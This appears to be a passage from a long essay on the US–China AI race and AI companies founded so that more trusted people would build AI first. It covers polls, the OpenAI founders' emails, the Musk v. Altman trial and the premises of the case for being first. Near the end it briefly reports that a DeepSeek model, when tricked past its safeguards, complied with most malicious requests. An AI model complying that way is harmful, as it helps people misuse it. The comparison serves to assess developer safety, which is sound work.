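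Other sponsors have interests too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll in which AI guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' jobs AI threatens, paid for that poll. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, has the opposite leaning because it wants to strengthen America's position in technological competition, yet their poll still found 80% in favour of keeping safety rules, including 79% of Republicans. It is therefore hard to dismiss the public's caution as a result of how cautious organisations phrased their questions.

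Pollsters can more easily change how much people will sacrifice for their country to lead. America's New Majority Project, which tests political messages, found that 66% of Americans preferred to limit rapid AI development and 19% to allow it. It advises that the threat of China becoming the world leader can soften support for limits, though rapid development remains a minority position.

### Experiments with the framing

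Comparing polls is a poor way to measure a message's effect, because the polls also differ in their samples and questions. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read different messages avoids this problem. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in 2018, as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults for their report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019).

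They told all participants that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing further. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- a nationalist article, which quoted a national security official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- an article on the risk of war, which quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could end in catastrophe
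- an article on common humanity, which quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people

Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

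On average people weakly agreed with both statements, and whether a person agreed with one was almost unrelated to whether they agreed with the other. The articles mostly made little difference, except that the one about the risk of war clearly lowered support for military investment. The nationalist article did not noticeably raise that support, perhaps because people who liked the argument had already heard it.

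Participants answered years before ChatGPT, when an AI arms race was a remote idea to most of them, and a single short article is much less exposure than years of speeches about beating China. Military AI is also only part of what people now mean by leading. Still, the result slightly supports those who want to warn the public about the race itself, because people who read about a contest with a rival power came away less keen on it, at least when the article described how it might end.

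A more recent pilot experiment used a much more dramatic message. Its 42 participants, recruited from a LessWrong Telegram channel, estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation in the next hundred years. About half first imagined being the president of the United States. In the scenario, a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, China plans to hand it control of systems including the military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. About eight of the people who read this (38%) said they would order the strike.

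One might expect such a story to make cooperation seem hopeless. Instead, readers gave higher estimates for all four kinds:

| Kind of cooperation | Without the scenario | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
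| Most AI research moved to a joint international project | 13% | 20% |

Very little follows from this. If people's estimates typically lie 25 percentage points from the average, which is plausible for questions this vague, two groups of 21 would commonly differ by about 8 points by chance. The largest difference here was 9. A combined test of the four answers gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 25. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one unusually hopeful person can raise all four averages at once. The participants were also far from typical of the public, and they estimated what would happen, not what they wanted to happen. For example, someone might expect a treaty because they expect something terrifying to happen first.

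### Whom people trust to build it

Wanting a country to lead in AI is different from trusting anyone in it to build AI. Zhang and Dafoe also showed each participant five organisations from a longer list and asked how much confidence they had in each to develop AI in the public's best interests (*Appendix B*). About half expressed a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%). The figure was 44% for technology companies and 40% for nonprofits, which then included OpenAI. It was 41% for an international research organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, well above the 30% for the US civilian government.

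Respondents did not trust the US civilian government more than CERN, which suggests they weren't simply trusting whatever was American. But the list included no Chinese company or foreign army, so the answers don't show how Americans would choose between their own side and a rival.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that put similar questions to 524 machine learning researchers. The researchers placed high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. They differed sharply from the public about the military. Their distrust of Chinese companies fits an in-group preference, but their trust in international bodies does not. They also came from many countries, so "their own side" differs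 from one respondent to another. They answered in 2019, before the frontier companies gained most of their present power and wealth.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans who want their country to lead in AI must therefore distrust the people running the companies that would build it.

### Does thinking AI matters make people want to win?

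None of this shows that people who think AI is more important have a stronger preference for their own side to be first. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports the closest evidence, from a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. In the survey, 37% rated the importance of US leadership in AI 10 out of 10. People who said they were more familiar with AI gave higher ratings, even after RAND adjusted for age, sex and education, but they were no more worried than others about China becoming the leader.

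RAND infers that people familiar with AI are motivated more by the technology's opportunities than by fear of China. This fits the laboratory finding that people often favour their own group without hostility to another, but it fits the central claim less well. If people wanted America to be first because they thought the winner would shape the future, those who cared more about an American lead should also have feared a Chinese one more.

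Familiarity with AI is a poor measure of how important someone thinks it is. A person can use ChatGPT every day and consider it just a better search engine, while someone who has never used it worries about superintelligence. Even a perfect measure wouldn't show whether people believed AI was important before they wanted their country to lead. A patriot who hears that America must win the AI race may conclude that AI is important.

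Comparing groups across surveys doesn't settle the matter either. In Pew's data, older Americans are keener than younger ones for their country to lead. They are also more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's data, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, against 41% of those under 35. Women, by contrast, are more worried about AI than men but less keen for their country to lead. We don't know from either comparison whether the same individuals hold both views.

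A better survey would measure belief in AI's importance directly, perhaps by asking people to rank AI against electricity, nuclear weapons and climate change. It would then ask them to rank several futures: their own country builds powerful AI first, a rival does, an international project does so ten years later, or nobody does. To control for ordinary patriotism, researchers could also ask how much the same people want their country to lead in batteries or space travel, and compare that with how much they want it to lead in AI. If belief in AI's importance leads people to want their own country to build it first, the gap should grow with that belief. If Karnofsky is also right about why, the gap should grow less among people who think the builders could lose control of the AI.

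A survey of about 800 people would have a four-in-five chance of detecting even a weak link (a correlation of 0.1) between believing AI is important and wanting one's own country to lead. Testing whether fear of losing control of AI weakens that link would take several times as many people. Researchers should also run the survey in China and Europe, since every public poll described here is of Americans, and survey the same people again a year later to see which view changed first.

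## AI companies founded so that someone more trusted would get there first

DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence exist at least partly because some people thought AI was too important to leave to others. Their founders asked staff, donors and the public to trust them, and most offered a safeguard, such as an ethics board or a nonprofit parent, in case good character was not enough.

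People who call a founder trustworthy may mean that he has good intentions, that he knows how to make AI safe, that he can keep a promise when doing so becomes hard, or that he has settled who will direct the company later. A founder can have one of these qualities without the others. He may mean well but not know how to make a superintelligence safe, or he may know how but lose control of his company.

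### DeepMind and its buyer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who now wants AI development stopped, helped DeepMind get its first major investment. Justen describes how Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel at a party in 2010. Thiel invested within weeks. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky had wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, but by 2001 he was working on how to make it friendly.

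Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders wanted Google's money and computers without giving it control of AGI. According to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. Under the agreement, Google could not take over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own authority, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. Hassabis also sold on the condition that Google would not use the technology for purposes such as autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a later commentary.

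So the founders did not simply trust their buyer. They relied on a contract and on a board whose members Google never named publicly.

### "Someone other than Google"

DeepMind's ethics board evidently did not reassure the founders of OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public, and the company released more in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

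On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world. His argument depends on AI being inevitable, and he did not explain why Google would handle it badly or why his own group would do better.

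Musk had his own reason. He testified in 2026 that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once accused him of favouring his own species because he put human survival first, and he called Page's position "insane", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In a February 2016 email, he told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence in the email that DeepMind had such a philosophy.

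A month after his first message, Altman proposed how to govern the new project. Its purpose would be to build general AI before anyone else did and use it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied within a day, "Agree on all". Both men feared that one company would control AGI, but their plan left the hardest decisions about it to five wealthy Americans, including themselves.

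The founders soon dropped the five-person plan, and they described the project differently to outsiders. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that entering the field as a neutral group was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent.

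OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no duty to earn a return for investors. Altman had also planned for its bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

### Leaving OpenAI

Three of the five companies came out of disputes at OpenAI. According to Justen, seven senior employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. They set it up as a public benefit corporation, which is allowed to weigh a public purpose against profit. They later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Moskovitz, one of Altman's original five, was a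 major early investor in Anthropic.

Amodei gives his reasons for starting the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thought the chance of an AI disaster depended on how developers trained and tested their systems, and on whether they would hold one back when something looked wrong, while some people imagined that the chance was fixed. If he was right, it matters a great deal who the developers are.

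Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in March 2023, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. By then he distrusted OpenAI as well as Google. He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would probably want to keep humanity around because people are an interesting part of it. This theory of what would make an AI safe puts no check on the AI's owner. Musk did register xAI as a benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* reports that when his lawyer raised the danger of extinction at the 2026 trial, the judge called it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks.

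Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped remove Altman as chief executive in 2023, left the following year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its founders said the company would build only a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it was finished, so that commercial pressure could not hurry them. Futurism connects Sutskever's departure with a warning he gave Musk in 2017 about one person gaining control of AGI.

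### Good intentions

The founders' private emails are often as high-minded as their public statements. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. But he put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and the same email contained a plan to grow from about 40 people to 900 within four years. He may have been entirely sincere, but a company that recruits people by being good has a commercial reason to look good, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would behave just as well without that reason.

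Insiders also had trouble judging whom to trust. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about their negotiations over a for-profit company. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their own decisions and kept them from objecting to the control Musk wanted. They also told Altman, after nearly two years of working with him, that they had been unable to trust his judgement fully, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

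At the trial, Musk's lawyer began questioning Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His answer is weak evidence that he is trustworthy, since nearly all of Tappin and McKay's volunteers rated themselves as more moral than the average person.

Karpf, one of Amodei's critics, believes that Amodei means what he writes about the danger of AI, but does not believe the same of Altman or Musk. He still objects to giving Amodei so much power because he thinks Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of this concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. If Karpf is right, even sincere good intentions determine what a company does only when little money is at stake.

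### Competence at safety

None of the safeguards so far helps establish that the people it protects know how to make AI safe. OpenAI's founders were confident that they knew how. In July 2017 Sutskever reported progress against adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make an AI system get the answer wrong. "We will completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August," he wrote. Researchers still have not solved the problem. Six months after Sutskever's prediction, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

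These were able people, and Sutskever was right that enormous computers would matter so much, which was harder to foresee. But their forecasts are a reason to discount any founder's claim that his team can make AI safe in time.

In July 2025, about six months after joining Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky defended the company's record in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His clearest example is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. He thinks such measures have greatly reduced the risk that someone will use AI to make a chemical or biological weapon.

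Karnofsky is less sure about misaligned AI. Many companies have copied methods of shaping a model's behaviour, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He acknowledges that some critics think these methods spread because they make AI more useful, and doubt that they lead towards safety at all. He calls the science of making AI safe "immature" and says nobody knows yet whether it will succeed. By his account, a careful company is better than a careless one at preventing misuse, but it is unclear whether it would also be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

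### Promises under pressure

OpenAI's openness was conditional within a month of its launch. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a correspondent who thought that publishing AI research for everyone might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took "Open" to mean that everyone should share the benefits, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". For now, he thought sharing everything was right, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". This may have been the wiser policy, but people who joined or donated because of the name could not have known about it.

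The need for money put more strain on the nonprofit structure. In 2017, while training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers found that they needed much more computing power than expected. Sutskever told Musk that the company must have the best AI results each year and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion worth of hardware, but donors were unlikely to give anything close to that, so the founders began to plan a for-profit company. Musk forwarded a news story about China's ambition to lead the world in AI as "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and sketched the stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018, and then a government project, marked "when: ??".

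A nonprofit content to do useful research could have lived on donations, but one that had to reach AGI before Google could not. OpenAI's goal of getting there ahead of people it trusted less was supposed to make it trustworthy. That goal also made the promise too expensive to keep, even if nobody became greedy.

Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, seems to have tried to prevent the change. In September 2017 Musk's associate Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, "Holden" was irked by the move to a for-profit and might offer a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, about a hundredth of Sutskever's upper estimate for hardware alone. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. It completed a fuller conversion in October 2025.

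Musk asked the court to undo that conversion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and award tens of billions of dollars in damages. He had first pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI but gave about 38 million. OpenAI's lawyer replied that nobody had shown any restriction on his donations or any commitment to remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. After three weeks of testimony in May 2026, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

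The jury therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promise, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Nor did it reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away its employees for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If the terms of a donation are only a shared understanding among founders, a court may have nothing to enforce, and three years may pass before the donor realises he should complain.

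DeepMind's promise about weapons lasted longer. Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, resigned after Google agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, as he describes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He had sent Hassabis a proposal, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it until Google had signed. Managers had insisted that Google would not sign. According to Turner, the contract does not restrict the use of Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. This is only his side of the story, but the deal he describes is the kind that DeepMind's sale to Google was meant to rule out.

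Anthropic has also given way to competitive pressure. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and promised not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. Amodei, however, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission.

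Karnofsky had warned of such changes. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone who trusted an AI company because of an ironclad pledge would be disappointed, because the situation changes quickly and a promise that looked wise may later look foolish to the people who made it. He thinks companies shouldn't make such promises at all, and would rather judge a company by its whole record of decisions, or trust none of them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought OpenAI had kept perhaps 40% of what it seemed to promise in its early years.

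Karnofsky's advice is sensible for someone choosing an employer, but it is less helpful to everyone else, who will live with the results whether or not they trust the company. A company's past decisions also mainly show how it handled the pressures it has already faced, and the pressure will be greatest when AGI is close.

### Who is in charge later

OpenAI's founders fell out over who would control the company. During the 2017 negotiations, Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Under his plan, the board would grow to perhaps sixteen people, and he would end up with about a quarter of the influence.

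Brockman and Sutskever did not believe that Musk would give up control once AGI was close. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They were asking Musk to accept a limit even if he was the right person, because he might change or someone else might take his place.

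According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Musk said he had not thought about it much, but that perhaps it should pass to his children. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of one meeting when they refused him absolute control, and that he had feared Musk would hit him, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Both men were defending themselves against Musk's lawsuit when they testified, but the emails from 2017 support their claim that they worried about his control.

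OpenAI kept a nonprofit board with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Former members testified that they did so because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Employees protested, and he was back in five days. The board could not run the company without the staff, who were free to go elsewhere, and many of whom stood to gain from its success.

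The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google without getting it. According to The Verge's account of the story, a different ethics board, staffed mostly by senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's future work. DeepMind said that it still had operational autonomy and its parent company's full support. By August 2026, Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) was describing a further shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. But DeepMind depends on Google for money and computers, so it is in a weak position to insist on an old agreement.

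Anthropic's trust has power similar to that of OpenAI's old board, because whoever chooses the directors can eventually replace the chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake, which removes one temptation, but employees and investors could still make a lawful decision unworkable, as they did at OpenAI.

### One more racer

Critics of these companies object that each one, however well-meaning, adds another competitor to the race. OpenAI's first months show how a new company can intensify competition. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk called for still higher pay, arguing that without the best researchers they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and asked his colleagues to give the company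 a strong sense of urgency.

Releasing products can bring AGI nearer, though bidding for researchers does not by itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a few months later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to compete better. OpenAI's founders had hoped to be a counterweight to Google, but they also gave it a reason to hurry and to tighten its control over DeepMind, whose founders had bargained for independence.

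Distrust can also keep producing competitors indefinitely, because each new company is one more that others may come to distrust. Altman and Musk did not trust Google, Amodei and his colleagues did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and Musk came to distrust both companies. In some models of races, extra teams can lower safety even when none of them is reckless.

Amodei replies that a careful company can improve the whole industry, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and the public can supervise developers better if the company explains the risks. Competition for staff also helps. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the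 practice.

He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits to "a real tension", because the leading company has the most influence over the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this.

Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for being first. If a company in second or third place can set much of the same example, it could give up some speed and keep most of the benefit. But the essay also contains a separate argument for speed, since Amodei holds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

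The evidence for the Race to the Top comes mostly from people who work at Anthropic. The idea is plausible for practices that recruits can see and that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a safety policy. A rival has less reason to copy a practice that would delay its next model by a year. Karpf also suspects that Amodei is seeking an advantage for Anthropic when he asks the government to require every company to run the tests Anthropic already runs.

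To settle their disagreement, the two sides would need to compare how much Anthropic lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe through its research and example with how much it raises the risk by speeding up AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk would be 20% without Anthropic, and that its research and example reduce this to 18%. Suppose also that its presence makes powerful AI arrive six months sooner, and that each extra year of preparation would have lowered the risk by four percentage points. Losing half a year then adds two points, which cancels the benefit. Anthropic would lower the risk overall if rivals copied it more than this assumes or would have wasted the extra time, and would raise it if the opposite were true.

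### Karnofsky's tigers

Karnofsky warned in 2021 that people would drift too easily towards competition, but he now says that Anthropic should care a lot about winning. He told 80,000 Hours that he is not a neutral party, because he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei. He joined the company partly because a nonprofit's great asset is its neutrality, and nobody would have thought him neutral wherever he worked. He doesn't think that everyone concerned about AI should work at a company like Anthropic.

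His other reasons are that only a competitive company can make safety measures easy enough for rivals to adopt, put pressure on rivals by winning recruits, and tell the world how the most capable models behave. A few years earlier he had doubted that any company could do this and still keep up. He now thinks Anthropic does, partly because its ability to hire unusually good people gives it some slack to use for safety, though he warns that this may not last.

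Karnofsky also rejects the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. He accepts the moral rule people draw from such dilemmas, that you should hold back (from littering, for example) if the world would be better off with everyone who thinks like you holding back. But the rule applies only when other people's choices tend to match yours. Karnofsky thinks most of the people racing to build AI do not share his fears, so he cannot infer from his own restraint that they would hold back too. He compares the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness, where there is no partner to betray. If Anthropic withdrew, he thinks, its rivals would be delighted and would hire some of its staff.

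He then imagines that everyone in the world who considers AI very dangerous stays away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow slightly because the companies would be missing talented people. He would welcome the delay by itself, since he thinks the world would do better to go more slowly, and that there would probably be a pause if everyone agreed with him. But he thinks that losing careful people from the companies would do more harm than the delay would do good.

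Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might once have been a fair description, since in 2019 there were few serious competitors and their leaders were all fairly worried. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said that if people like him had withdrawn ten years earlier, the slowdown would have been bigger, though still moderate. But the extra time would have been less useful, because few people were ready to use it for safety research. By his reasoning, OpenAI's founders sped up AI development more than a new company would today, but the time lost was less useful.

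The argument depends on what the other competitors privately want. Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if everybody secretly wished to slow down, and astonished if this were true of Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China. Fourteen months later, when Amodei called for a slower pace, Musk and Altman both responded favourably. That is some evidence against Karnofsky, though agreeing with an essay did not commit them to anything. Musk accepting a limit that held back his own company while it was behind would be much stronger evidence.

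## The argument for being first, premise by premise

The boldest argument for being first is about rival countries, not the rival companies Karnofsky describes. It holds that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence before China does, and its defenders present this as a plan for safety as well as victory.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). A few months later, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes at length. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its worst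 enemies were better off if they stopped competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) turns this hope into advice for policymakers by describing two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

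The political scientist Sarah Kreps supports the argument in a different way. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that reaching AGI quickly may be safer than approaching it slowly, though she does not call for any particular country to get there first.

Put together in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

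1. Someone will build superintelligence soon anyway.
2. The first builder gains lasting power over everyone else.
3. The builder can control what it builds.
4. Our side would use that power better than the rival would.
5. Trying to be first adds less danger than it removes.

A purely selfish version of the argument doesn't need the fourth premise. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that any state has reason to fear domination by another, regardless of which is more virtuous. But people with an in-group preference think the whole world will be better off if their side wins, so they need all five premises.

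### Someone will build it soon anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable." There is good evidence that it is coming soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that when the essay appeared, AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. A year earlier, forecasters differed widely. In one collection, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

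The word "anyway" needs separate support, because it implies that America could not prevent superintelligence by holding back. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an enormous effort once its leaders understand the stakes. He notes that China can already make chips as fine as those in Nvidia's A100, an American AI chip from 2020, and that in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He adds that China could steal the algorithms it lacks. He compares people who dismiss China to those who dismissed Google when ChatGPT came out.

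But very few countries could build superintelligence soon. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies at the frontier, and says a shortage of chips is holding them back. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If export controls can delay Chinese AI by a year or two, as Anthropic hopes, when superintelligence is built depends partly on what governments do. The American and Chinese governments might also agree to wait.

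Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such an agreement is feasible, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could easily observe. Inspectors would learn few military secrets if each country kept its largest AI training centres separate from its military computers.

Tegmark would start without a treaty, with each country adopting binding AI safety standards in its own interest. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, but could not deploy AGI until they had shown they could control it. Once America and China had both adopted such standards, they would share an interest in making other countries follow.

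Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because a country could gain too much by cheating. When America and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a secret programme to build more would not have let either overpower the other. If a lead of a few months in AI gave a country total superiority, a secret programme could let it overpower its rivals. This objection is serious, but only if such a short lead would be decisive.

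His opponents Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede part of the point. They expect better algorithms and hardware to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, so that nobody could stop progress by monitoring or attacking them. It is therefore fair to assume that somebody will be able to build superintelligence in the long run. But the case for hurrying depends on somebody building it in the next few years whatever America does, which is much less clear.

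### The first builder gains lasting power

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

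He attributes this result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons and better sensors. He argues that billions of AI scientists could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be 20 or 30 years ahead in weapons.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example does not show what would happen to a country that has them. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons too, with sensors that find hidden submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

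He also explains why the winner's power might last. Dictators have always needed people to enforce their rule, and those people could rebel, but robot soldiers and police would never rebel if they were programmed to obey perfectly.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. According to the editors' summary in the 2025 collection, he argues that the attacker could never test such a complex operation in the real world, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, isolate its computers from the internet and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade.

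Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single level of AI guarantees victory. If AI systems could be numbered by capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. Keeping a rival far enough behind would be hard. Catching up is cheaper than leading, because the follower can learn from the leader's models. It may also be able to steal them. On a security scale from 1 to 5, where 5 would stop the most determined attack by a powerful state, experts generally put AI companies at 2 or 3. A rival that could neither copy nor steal the models could still sabotage the leader's data centres.

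Anthropic claims less than Aschenbrenner does. It warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. It expects a continuing contest in which a country with slightly weaker models could still gain the advantage by using them more widely at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. This view is easier to believe, but it is a weaker reason to take risks, because if the leader's power is neither decisive nor permanent, coming second is bad but the loser can recover.

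The best reply is that a small lead could grow very fast. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as AI takes over the research. A country a few months behind might then never catch up, even if it stole the leader's model from a month earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that AI that improves itself this quickly is also the kind its makers are most likely to lose control of, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

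### The builder can control what it builds

Those who want America to build powerful AI first accept that developers might fail to control it. Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly because he thinks developers may have to pause for six months at a critical moment, or spend much of their computing power on making AI safe instead of more capable.

Another argument, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and then criticise, is that safety research depends on progress in AI. Researchers may be unable to learn how to control a very capable system until they have one to study, and such a system could also do much of the research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, and would gain little.

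Anthropic adds that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These differences are large, but they concern the misuse of models rather than control over them.

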